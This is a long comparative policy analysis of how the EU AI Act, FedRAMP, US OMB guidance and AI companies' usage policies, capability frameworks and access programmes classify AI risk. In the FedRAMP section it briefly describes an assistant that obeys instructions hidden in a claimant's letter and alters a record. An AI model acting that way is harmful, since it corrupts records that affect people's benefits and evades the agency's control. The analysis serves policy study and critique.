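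| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Showing officials where earlier benefit decisions were inconsistent | Working out criteria from past decisions and proposing a new result |
| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending what to do about the claim |

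The conditions for exemption share the idea that an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The European Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, but a provider whose system meets one of them does not have to show separately that the system is low-risk. This makes the exemption quick to apply, but it also means that whether a system is exempt depends on a description of its task, without any measurement of its errors. For example, a program that converts scanned visa documents into text has a narrow procedural task, but if it misreads a date of birth, an official may refuse the visa.

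A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The draft's example is a tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions. It might have qualified under the third condition, but it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it remains high-risk. Software that scores job applicants would be ineligible for the same reason.

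The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies. It must write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database, where buyers can look it up. The July amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. National authorities can ask for the reasoning, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

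### Human reviewers and chains of agents

In the invented hospital, physicians' review cut the rate of serious errors in discharge summaries tenfold. For a use on the Annex III list, the European Commission would not let such a review change the system's class. It reasons that a reviewer does not change what the system is for, and that high-risk status also requires human oversight. Human involvement can matter under Article 6(3), but only as evidence that the system's own task is minor.

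This rule stops a provider from leaving the high-risk tier by telling customers to check every result, which busy customers might not do. But it also puts very different deployments in one category. One employer's recruiters may read every application, while another's read only the twenty that the software ranks highest. A strong applicant whom the software wrongly ranks 200th has a chance only with the first employer. Both employers may be using the same high-risk system, covered by the same conformity assessment.

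The Commission's draft also covers systems made of several parts, including groups of AI agents. If the parts' joint output materially influences a decision about someone in a listed use, together they count as one high-risk system. For example, one agent might extract qualifications from CVs, a second compare them with the job description, and a third fill the interview slots. The first and third could each seem to perform only a narrow procedural task, but the three agents together decide who gets an interview, so the exemption would apply to none of them. A part is excluded from the high-risk system only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the decision.

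The Commission says it wants to prevent companies from avoiding the rules by splitting up a system, which can also hide risk from testers. The rule implies that somebody should assess the whole chain of agents. But if an employer connects agents from three vendors, none of the vendors may have seen the whole chain.

### When a general-purpose assistant counts as high-risk

Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. The provider of a general-purpose assistant may say little more there than that it helps people with their work.

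Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat a system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses if the provider presents it as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" without consistently limiting its use or excluding high-risk uses. The system would then be classified as high-risk. This would apply particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promoted them. For instance, a company's ban on hiring decisions in its terms would not exclude that use if its website showed the assistant comparing candidates.

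The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk unless the provider takes clear steps, across all its documents, to rule out high-risk uses. The firm warns that this "may set a high bar" because many providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public sector decisions. The Commission's position is easy to defend when a company advertises such a use, because the company can hardly deny intending it, but harder to defend when a company advertises no particular use and only fails to exclude any.

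Paragraph 12 may also be open to challenge in court. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of the Act. The Act separates a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside that purpose, but Paragraph 12 makes foreseeability part of the test for intended purpose. A provider could argue that this counts uses it never intended as intended. The Commission could reply that a use is not misuse if the provider has invited customers to use the product for anything.

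If paragraph 12 remains, the provider of a general-purpose assistant will have two main options. It can accept high-risk status and show that the assistant meets the requirements for every listed use it has left open, which might require separate evidence on exam marking, credit scoring and asylum claims. Or it can exclude those uses clearly and everywhere. Many providers will probably choose the second option because it is much cheaper. Any customer who wants to use the assistant for an excluded purpose would then have to do the assessment.

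### Customers who become providers

Article 25 makes this shift of responsibility explicit. A deployer, importer, distributor or other third party takes on a provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

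Suppose an employer buys a writing assistant whose provider has ruled out use in hiring, and then sets it up to score applicants. The employer has changed the purpose and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must carry out the conformity assessment, manage the system's risks and write the technical documentation, although it did not build the assistant and may know little about the model inside. The employer's position is less clear if one recruiter pastes a few CVs into the assistant without telling anyone. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

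The July amendment normally requires the original provider to give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow access for testing. But if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, it does not have to cooperate or hand over its documentation.

Paragraph 12 gives companies a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses, and this exception frees those that do so from helping customers who go ahead anyway. The exception is fair to a company that never wanted its product used in hiring, but it could leave the employer responsible for a safety assessment without the information needed to carry it out.

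Another part of Article 25 may fill some of the gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, including any AI model, to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. Authorities can fine companies that break either rule. The text does not make clear how the duty to reach an agreement fits with the exception for excluded uses.

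### Separate duties for the model

The Act also has a chapter on general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2025. The Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. It must also give companies that want to build the model into their own systems the information they need to understand its capabilities and limitations and meet their own duties. Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum this information must cover, including the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable use policy, its architecture and size, the inputs and outputs it handles, instructions for integrating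 it, and information about its data. The list does not include test results. Providers of open-source models don't have to supply this information unless the model poses systemic risk.

Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, which is easy to check against training records. The developer must then notify the Commission, but can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

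Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to do this. Its safety chapter concentrates on four dangers: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a commitment that requires each developer to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance.

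None of this shows whether a company's CV software treats applicants fairly. Even if a developer follows the whole Code, a company that builds a recruitment system on its model must still meet every requirement for high-risk systems. The two sets of duties fall on different companies and concern different failures. However, evidence from the model's developer, such as test results on hidden instructions, can save the recruitment company some work.

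Outsiders have limited ways to check such evidence. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society and two other civil society groups argue that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. By late November 2026, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response.

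### Delayed dates and missing standards

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the Annex III fields, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for Annex I products will follow on 2 August 2028. The European Union said it delayed the rules mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

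Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Later copies of the same type and model will also be exempt. The exemption suits machines made in identical units, but is harder to apply to an assistant whose provider replaces the underlying model every few months, because someone will have to decide whether each new model is a significant change in design.

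A provider that follows harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act they cover. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in 2023. According to the European Parliament, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work. The others were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, and following the Code of Practice does not give a provider the same presumption.

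Companies know which fields are on the Act's high-risk list but lack agreed tests for meeting its requirements in those fields. For example, a provider of recruitment software can establish today that its product is high-risk, but has no harmonised standard for testing it for bias.

The classification guidelines are late too. They were due in February 2026, as Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, and appeared in draft on 19 May. The compliance company Secure Privacy writes in *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission appears not to have adopted one by early December 2026.

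### How clear the categories are in practice

The case for listing fields in advance depends on whether companies can tell where their products belong. The appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in business in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023). It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, but it could not tell for the remaining 40%.

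That is a poor result for a scheme whose main attraction is predictability. The study is limited, though, because appliedAI works with companies that the Act would regulate and did the study while the law was still a draft. Legislators have since revised the text, and the Commission's guidelines now contain examples for each field, so the unclear share may well be lower today. Repeating the study with the final guidelines would show how much they help. The new study should include general-purpose assistants, whose classification depends on how their providers present them.

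The AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that when negotiators agreed the amendment in May 2026, the consumer organisation BEUC said it weakened key protections, while the trade associations CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called it a missed chance for deeper simplification. The Commission answers the charge of excessive regulation by saying that the list of high-risk uses is short and closed. Most systems in the eight fields stay outside the high-risk tier, and the Commission can add a use only under conditions set by the Act. Legislators defended the delay by arguing that enforcing the rules without standards or authorities would have raised costs too much to justify keeping the original date.

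Both replies are reasonable, but with a closed list, a harmful use that nobody anticipated stays outside the tier until the Commission adds it, however often the system fails. The Act provides for a yearly review of the list, which should shorten the wait. Because of the postponement, there will also be little experience with the high-risk rules before 2028.

### Reusing an assessment under the Act

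For a high-risk system, one conformity assessment can support many deployments. The provider of an exam-marking system assesses it once and can then sell it to schools across the EU, provided they use it for the stated purpose. Each school must follow the instructions and oversee the system, but does not repeat the assessment. This approach depends on the assessment's results holding at each school, even where pupils write in different languages. The provider is supposed to account for such differences when it chooses its data and describes the system's limits.

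From 2 December 2027, some deployers will also have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which considers how their particular use could affect people's rights. These are mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must complete the assessment before they first use the system and update it if relevant circumstances change. Uuk reports that the Commission has published a draft template and is taking comments until 15 January 2027.

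Article 27 is a rare provision that explicitly allows assessments to be reused. In "similar cases", a deployer may rely on an impact assessment that it carried out earlier or on one from the system's provider. The Act does not define similarity. A welfare office that has assessed a system for checking housing benefit claims might reuse the result when it extends the system to disability benefit. Both uses fall under the same heading in Annex III, but disability claims depend on medical evidence, which the first assessment may not have covered.

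## Classifying by the worst consequence of failure and reusing the assessment: FedRAMP

The EU AI Act lets some deployers reuse an impact assessment in "similar cases", but the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the only one of the four schemes designed for reuse from the start. It assesses the security of a cloud service so that many US federal agencies can rely on the result. A cloud service is software that a company runs on its own computers and customers use over the internet. The Obama administration created the programme to speed up the government's move to the cloud. Before that, each agency vetted services separately and sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently, according to the news organisation ProPublica.

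Cloud security assessments are unusually easy to reuse. If twenty agencies subscribe to the same email service, the same engineers maintain the same servers for all of them. If an assessor finds that the company closes former employees' accounts within an hour, that finding applies to every customer. Because the agencies all use one product, nobody has to argue that two products share the causes of failure, as a maker must when it relies on an older medical device.

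### Rating information by the worst outcome

Federal agencies rate their own computer systems under FIPS 199, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004). It was published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the federal government. The standard covers three kinds of security failure. A loss of confidentiality means someone sees information without permission. A loss of integrity means someone changes or destroys it without permission. A loss of availability means people cannot get at the information or the system when they need it.

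The agency estimates how much harm each loss could do. The impact is low if the harm would be limited, such as a minor financial loss. It is moderate if the harm would be serious, which can include significant injury that does not threaten life. It is high if the harm would be severe or catastrophic, such as a death.

These ratings apply to types of information, and most systems hold several types. For each kind of loss, the system gets the highest rating given to any of its information types, which NIST calls the high water mark. A companion standard, FIPS 200, then sets the system's overall level at the highest of these three ratings. One of NIST's examples is a power plant whose control system distributes electricity to a large military installation.

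| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Not applicable | High | High |
| Routine administrative information | Low | Low | Low |
| The system, using the highest ratings | Low | High | High |
| The system, after the managers' adjustment | Moderate | High | High |

The managers raise the confidentiality rating because an intruder could also learn how the system works. The overall level is high, so the plant starts from the strictest set of controls for the whole system, including the part that holds routine paperwork.

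This method is cautious and fairly easy to apply, because one bad outcome is enough to set the level and nobody has to estimate how likely it is. NIST tells agencies to consider threats and weaknesses separately when they assess risk, so the level reflects how serious a failure could be but not how often the system will fail.

### What an agency can presume and what it must decide

U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies* (2023) requires an agency that wants a cloud service to check first whether FedRAMP has already approved it. If so, the agency must use the existing assessment as far as practicable, and the law presumes that assessment adequate. An agency that finds the material wholly or substantially deficient has to record its reasons. This reverses the practice in most fields, where someone who wants to rely on old tests has to justify doing so. As Congress wrote it in 2022,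 the section expires on 23 December 2027.

The presumption has limits. Each agency is still responsible for complying with federal information security law, and its head can demand extra protection where there is a demonstrable need. The presumption also applies only to the assessment, so an official in each agency must still decide whether to use the service, a decision called an authorization to operate. A FedRAMP package, like the FDA's proposed master file, contains shared evidence but is not permission to use the product.

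FedRAMP advises agencies to rate their own system first and then read the package with their own data, settings, connections and mission in mind. The agency should record which safeguards it sets up, which it operates and which it adds. For a chatbot, the company would usually protect the servers and keep customers' data separate, while the agency would decide who gets an account and which records the chatbot can search. The company can supply a tool that limits access by job role, but it cannot know which trainees should be kept away from medical files, and the tool offers no protection if the agency gives everyone administrator access. The agency's share of the work differs between deployments, so no shared assessment can cover it.

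### From impact levels to Certification Classes

Until May 2026, FedRAMP labelled cloud services low, moderate or high, the same words agencies use for their own systems. In a proposal published in January 2026, FedRAMP described the confusion that these labels and the word "authorized" had caused. Companies often thought authorization meant that any agency could start using their service at once, and some federal employees believed the same. Some security officials adopted services without reading the assessment because they thought FedRAMP or another agency was overseeing security for them.

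The proposal had six numbered levels, but FedRAMP adopted four lettered classes. According to its public record of changes, FedRAMP relabelled its listings on 4 May and released the full rules on 24 June. The rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027 (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026). The table shows what FedRAMP (2026) requires under 20x, its new route to certification.

| Class | Closest old label | Main evidence under 20x | Presumed adequate for |
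|---|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready, a preliminary status | A recent assessment under another accepted framework, such as a SOC 2 Type II security audit | Pilots and uses with very low risk |
| B | Low | An independent assessment, with automated checks recommended | Most low-impact systems |
| C | Moderate | An independent assessment, two automated checks for each security indicator and six months of results | Most low- and moderate-impact systems |
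| D | High | An independent assessment, four automated checks for each indicator and eighteen months of results | Most systems at any level |

A newer service can apply for Class C or D without the full history if it has started collecting the results and agrees to continue.

FedRAMP says that a class indicates "the level of assurance provided, not the level of security", so an agency can use it to judge how much evidence it will find about a service. A company with excellent security may choose Class B to avoid the expense of reporting to the government in more detail. The impact level describes how much is at stake in the agency's system, and an agency can use a Class B service in some moderate- or high-impact systems if it adds protections of its own.

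This is an improvement, because the old labels used one word for both the scrutiny a use needs and the evidence available to reuse. They also did little to distinguish services, since nearly 80% of certified services were at the moderate level, according to FedRAMP's *Important Considerations*. But many buyers will probably still assume Class D is safer than Class B. FedRAMP encourages that assumption when it explains the classes in terms of the old levels, as its July 2026 update did.

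The rules also limit the age of the evidence. For Classes B to D, an assessor must have finished the independent assessment within three months of the application. If the assessment is between three and nine months old, an assessor need only review what has changed since. This bridging test between two versions of one service makes sense for servers and accounts, but it may miss a great deal in an AI service. If a company replaced the model behind its chatbot without changing how it stores data or manages passwords, a security assessor might reasonably find little to retest, even though users would get quite different answers.

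### The fast track for conversational AI

FedRAMP used to be slow. FedRAMP (2025) described itself as "operating in crisis" in late 2024, when final approval took more than a year and sometimes almost two. Only a little over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. In August 2025 the programme began to give priority to conversational AI services that federal workers would use routinely. FedRAMP (2025) set five criteria, all of which a service had to meet:

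- features for large organisations, such as single sign-on and access control by role
- a guarantee to keep each customer's data separate, and to keep anything a model learns from that data inside the customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise
- demand from at least five major agencies, or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers
- availability through the government's main purchasing schedule
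- the ability to meet the 20x requirements within two months

None of these criteria concerns the accuracy of the answers. They select services that agencies want and that can pass a security assessment quickly.

ChatGPT joined the priority list in September 2025, and Perplexity, an AI search service, followed in November (Nazzaro, 2025, *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization*). *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) describes the situation a year later.

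| Company and service | Status under 20x, early November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Perplexity, Enterprise and API Platform | Full Class C, the first service to reach it |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Pilot Class C |
| Google, Gemini for Government | Pilot Class B |
| Anthropic | Certification in process |

Services with pilot certifications earned them before the June rules. OpenAI received its certification in April, when the label was still "Moderate".

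It is hard to tell how often agencies reuse these assessments. An earlier FedRAMP marketplace listing for Perplexity, from its time in Class B, showed one authorization and no reuses. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot services widely but admits, in a statement that Will quotes, that it lacks the data to show this. In July 2026 it also stopped publishing reuse figures, so outsiders can no longer see whether agencies are avoiding duplicate work, even though the programme is built on reuse.

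### What the certificate says about a model's behaviour

When OpenAI announced its certification, it said agencies were already using AI for tasks such as speeding up permits, drafting letters to residents, supporting public health analysis and writing software. One certificate can cover the service for all of these uses because the security of a server, unlike the accuracy of the chatbot's answers, doesn't depend on what people ask.

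A fully certified AI service can make a harmful mistake while every security control works. Suppose a benefits agency uses a Class C assistant to decide disability claims. The assistant misses the statement in a doctor's letter that the claimant cannot stand for more than ten minutes, and the agency refuses the claim. Nobody broke into the system, the data stayed encrypted and the service ran all day. Under FIPS 199, the error is not a loss of integrity either, because the assistant had permission to write its assessment and nobody changed or destroyed information without permission.

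A model's bad behaviour can also be a security failure, as when an assistant obeys instructions hidden in a claimant's letter and alters a record. The seven security indicators that a Class A provider must address cover subjects such as logging changes, restricting network traffic and reviewing staff training, but none specifically covers instructions planted in documents. An agency buying at a higher class would have to check the package to see whether anyone had tested for such instructions.

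FIPS 199 also makes a simplifying assumption that fits AI poorly. NIST explains in a footnote that the standard rates information but not the programs that process it, on the assumption that the worst case for the information is also the worst case for the system. This works for software that stores and retrieves records, but less well for an assistant that reads only published rules and tells callers what they are entitled to. Disclosing those rules would harm nobody, but a wrong answer could leave a caller unable to pay the rent.

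### The separate category of high-impact AI

The US government deals with such mistakes through a different category, "high-impact" AI, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) created in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). An agency's AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. As under the EU AI Act, having a person check the output does not by itself take a use out of the category.

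The memo lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including deciding who gets benefits, screening applicants for federal jobs and diagnosing patients. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must say so in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. OMB states that this review is separate from authorizing information systems. The benefits agency would therefore need both the review and an authorization, and the assistant's Class C certificate would be little help with the review.

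Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must run tests that reflect the results it expects in real use. If it lacks access to the model, it can query the service and examine the answers, or send the vendor test data and collect the results. The agency must also write an impact assessment and have a colleague who did not work on the system review it. After deployment, the agency must monitor performance, train operators, provide suitable human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. It must stop any use that does not comply.

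Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably hinder critical work. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and confirm every year that the waiver is still valid.

The OMB memo also encourages reuse by asking agencies to streamline approvals for uses that are "closely related in their deployment context" and have substantially similar risk profiles. This is more precise than the EU's "similar cases" because the uses must resemble each other in both setting and risk, though agencies have to work out for themselves how to show this. The memo's definition of a significant modification covers any change to the AI, or to the context of its use, that makes earlier evaluations misleading. This is a good description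 of when an assessment no longer applies, but an agency will often need new tests to find out whether a change has had that effect.

The memo was still in force in April 2026, the deadline for agencies to adopt the required practices. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes a mixed response from the 28 agencies it contacted. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on its practices for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and either retired four others or returned them to development. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security had not published updated inventories. Few agencies mentioned waivers, but the Department of Energy had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it classed the tool as not high-impact.

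Reclassification may be a bigger loophole than waivers. FedScoop found that the Department of Energy had moved two of Microsoft's Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. These inventory entries name products, although OMB's category applies to uses. The new label may well be right for most of what staff do with Copilot, such as drafting emails, but a manager could use the same assistant to compare job candidates.

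### Criticism of FedRAMP's reviews

The most detailed criticism of FedRAMP concerns one of the security reviews it was set up to do. In 2026 ProPublica investigated FedRAMP's approval of GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data. The Justice Department authorised the product in early 2020 and soon deployed it. FedRAMP then asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. FedRAMP staff spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions but never got the detail they wanted, and FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023.

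A new director restarted the review in 2024. The second team finished reviewing only two of the many services in the package and reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks. According to an internal summary, one practical reason was that refusal would have affected agencies already using the product.

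Reuse made it harder for FedRAMP to reject GCC High as more agencies adopted it. Agencies could deploy the product while FedRAMP was reviewing it, and they took the Justice Department's decision as a sign that it met federal standards. Any mistake in the Justice Department's review could therefore have been repeated across the government.

ProPublica also questions the independence of the outside assessors, because the companies they assess hire and pay them. A former reviewer said that two firms hired by Microsoft, Kratos and Coalfire, had privately admitted they could not get enough information for a proper assessment. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and Coalfire declined to answer questions. People who had worked for FedRAMP called it little more than a rubber stamp. It had shrunk to about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest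 in a decade, while it issued approvals at a record pace.

The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, did not respond to questions about GCC High. It said the programme had strengthened its oversight since 2020, and that auditors who meet professional standards have no inherent conflict of interest when the vendor pays them. It also said FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide. Microsoft said it had provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had never passed on the reviewers' finding.

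The agency's account of FedRAMP's role fits the new classes well, but it is a weak defence of the GCC High decision, because missing information was what the reviewers complained about. It also leaves the final judgement of whether a service is secure enough to individual agencies, which ProPublica found often lack the staff to make it. If FedRAMP does not make that judgement, and an agency presumes that FedRAMP's package is adequate, nobody may have made it.

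The 20x rules could help, since a company seeking Class C must now supply automated checks and months of results, where it once supplied mostly written descriptions. FedRAMP has also become stricter about some conditions of certification, and every quarter it tests whether companies answer its messages and withdraws certification from those that don't. Withdrawing certification from a product that dozens of agencies use every day would be much harder.

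## Classifying by model capability and by user: the AI companies' tiers

A FedRAMP assessor checks how a company runs its service, but the company decides whether the model is safe to offer to everyone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google base that decision largely on what the model can do and who will use it.

This approach makes sense partly because, before release, only the developer and the testers it invites can examine the model, including versions without safeguards. The worst harms also depend little on a product's declared use, since someone planning a cyberattack can use an ordinary coding assistant and has no reason to declare the plan. Finally, the same request can be useful or dangerous depending on who makes it. For example, a hospital's security team and an intruder look for the same flaws in the hospital's software. Classifying by field, as the EU's list does, would treat them alike,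 but a company that controls access can ask users who they are.

This reasoning works best for deliberate misuse. It is much less useful when, for example, a hospital uses a model honestly and gets a wrong answer, so the companies have other rules for such cases. Altogether, the companies use three methods of classification.

| Kind of tier | What the company sorts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Uses | An insurer may use the model to refuse claims only if a qualified person reviews each refusal |
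| Safety framework | Models, by dangerous capability | A model that could help a science graduate make a known biological weapon gets stronger safeguards |
| Access programme | Users, by identity and purpose | A vetted security team may use the model to look for software flaws |

All three can apply to the same customer. A security team that passes Anthropic's checks must still follow its usage policy.

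### Usage policies

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas. It bans some uses, such as designing weapons or recommending whom the police should arrest. It allows others on conditions. If a customer uses the model to make a recommendation in any of eleven areas, including medicine, law, credit and employment, a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone relies on it. The customer must also tell the person affected that AI was involved. The policy allows most other uses without review, although any chatbot that talks to the public must disclose that it is AI.

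OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) have similar conditions but define them in less detail.

| Company | Uses allowed on conditions | What the customer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Recommendations in eleven high-risk areas | Have a qualified person review them, and disclose the use of AI |
| OpenAI | Tools that give other people advice requiring a licence | Involve a licensed professional appropriately |
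| OpenAI | High-stakes actions in twelve areas, such as housing, medicine and migration | Have a human review them |
| Google | Automated decisions that harm someone's rights in high-risk domains | Have a human supervise them |

Anthropic's conditions apply to the advice or decision that reaches a person, so much of the work leading up to it is exempt. A solicitor can have the model summarise case law without meeting the conditions, but must meet them when using it to advise a client about that client's own dispute. The policy also exempts some decisions that wholly favour the person concerned. An insurer can let the model pay a claim automatically where the law permits, but needs a reviewer to refuse or reduce one. This distinction is sensible because wrongly refusing a claim may leave a family without a home, which is worse than the insurer losing money on a claim it should not have paid.

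Agents have changed the problem, as OpenAI's latest policy revision shows. The *Usage policies* of November 2025 prohibited automating high-stakes "decisions" without human review. The revision refers to "actions" and includes transactions and submissions, so it would cover an agent that files someone's asylum application as well as a model that recommends refusing it.

None of the three policies requires the customer to measure how often the model makes mistakes or how often the reviewer catches them. The companies also have trouble checking whether a review happened. Anthropic monitors how customers use its products and can suspend those who break the rules, but a model's inputs and outputs seldom show whether a doctor read a draft carefully before approving it.

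OpenAI once tried to review applications one by one. Its changelog records case-by-case requirements in March 2021 and a process called App Review a year later. In October 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their applications, saying it would monitor for violations instead. ChatGPT came out three weeks later. The changelog doesn't explain the change, but reviewing each application before launch would have become much harder as the number of applications grew.

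### Capability levels in safety frameworks

A safety framework lists capabilities that could lead to catastrophe and the safeguards a company intends to have in place when a model has them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one rated Critical could create new ones. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. These levels depend on tests of what the model can do, unlike the EU's threshold, which is based on computing power.

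Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A CB-1 model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. A CB-2 model could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. A separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, sets two tiers for cyberattacks. A model in the first tier can help with known attack methods but depends on people for large operations, while one in the second can conduct whole operations alone and invent new methods.

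Deciding whether a model has reached a level takes much judgement. In one exercise for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic paired six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, with people skilled at using language models. It asked each pair to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three non-specialist pairs beat all the specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The pairs had 16 hours, and expert graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. With only six pairs, chance could explain part of the result. After this and other tests, Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

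For one kind of harm, a single capability level can cover a very large number of uses. If experts cannot get useful weapons advice from a model even after removing its safeguards, a tutoring app or a hospital assistant built on it is unlikely to give such advice either. The test result serves as an upper limit, so nobody has to test every product for this harm. The limit holds only if the testers found the most the model can do, which depends on how they set up the test, and if nobody later adds tools or training that raise it. Testing cannot set a similar limit on ordinary mistakes, because a model that seldom errs in the laboratory may err often in a clinic.

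### Access programmes

Some capabilities are too useful to block for everybody, so the companies vet users who want them. In November 2026, Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* listed a Cyber Verification Program for security teams and a Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers. Approval can cover only some safeguards. When Anthropic announced the biology programme in June, it planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for approved researchers but keep the cybersecurity ones, since biologists have no special need for hacking capabilities.

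OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. It lets people who verify their identity, and companies that apply for their teams, do defensive security work with fewer restrictions. OpenAI also has a GPT-6 Cyber model, which Anthropic lists beside its own Mythos 5.2 in a comparison of security skills. Outside security, OpenAI can exempt a partner from parts of its usage policy. It considers the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards, and the exemption covers only that partner and that use. This process is close to a separate assessment for each deployment, though OpenAI reserves exemptions for uses it would otherwise prohibit.

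Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, considered both capability and access in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023). A developer chooses a type of model and a type of release, such as open download or access through the company's own servers, and receives a matching list of recommended practices. The precautions for the same model differ depending on whether the developer can still withdraw it.

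Vetting can establish who a user is and what they say they want to do, but not whether they will use the model competently or whether a biology laboratory will keep its passwords safe.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic's 2026 releases show how these tiers work in practice. In February it gave its own staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's systems. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April Anthropic published a full system card but did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it offered access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work.

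Anthropic states in the system card that its decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It had judged the catastrophic risks covered by that safety framework to be low, and it restricted the model mainly because criminals could have used the model's hacking skills.

On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners, and Claude Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards, went to everyone. Axios pointed out in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. Anthropic said it had since built better ones.

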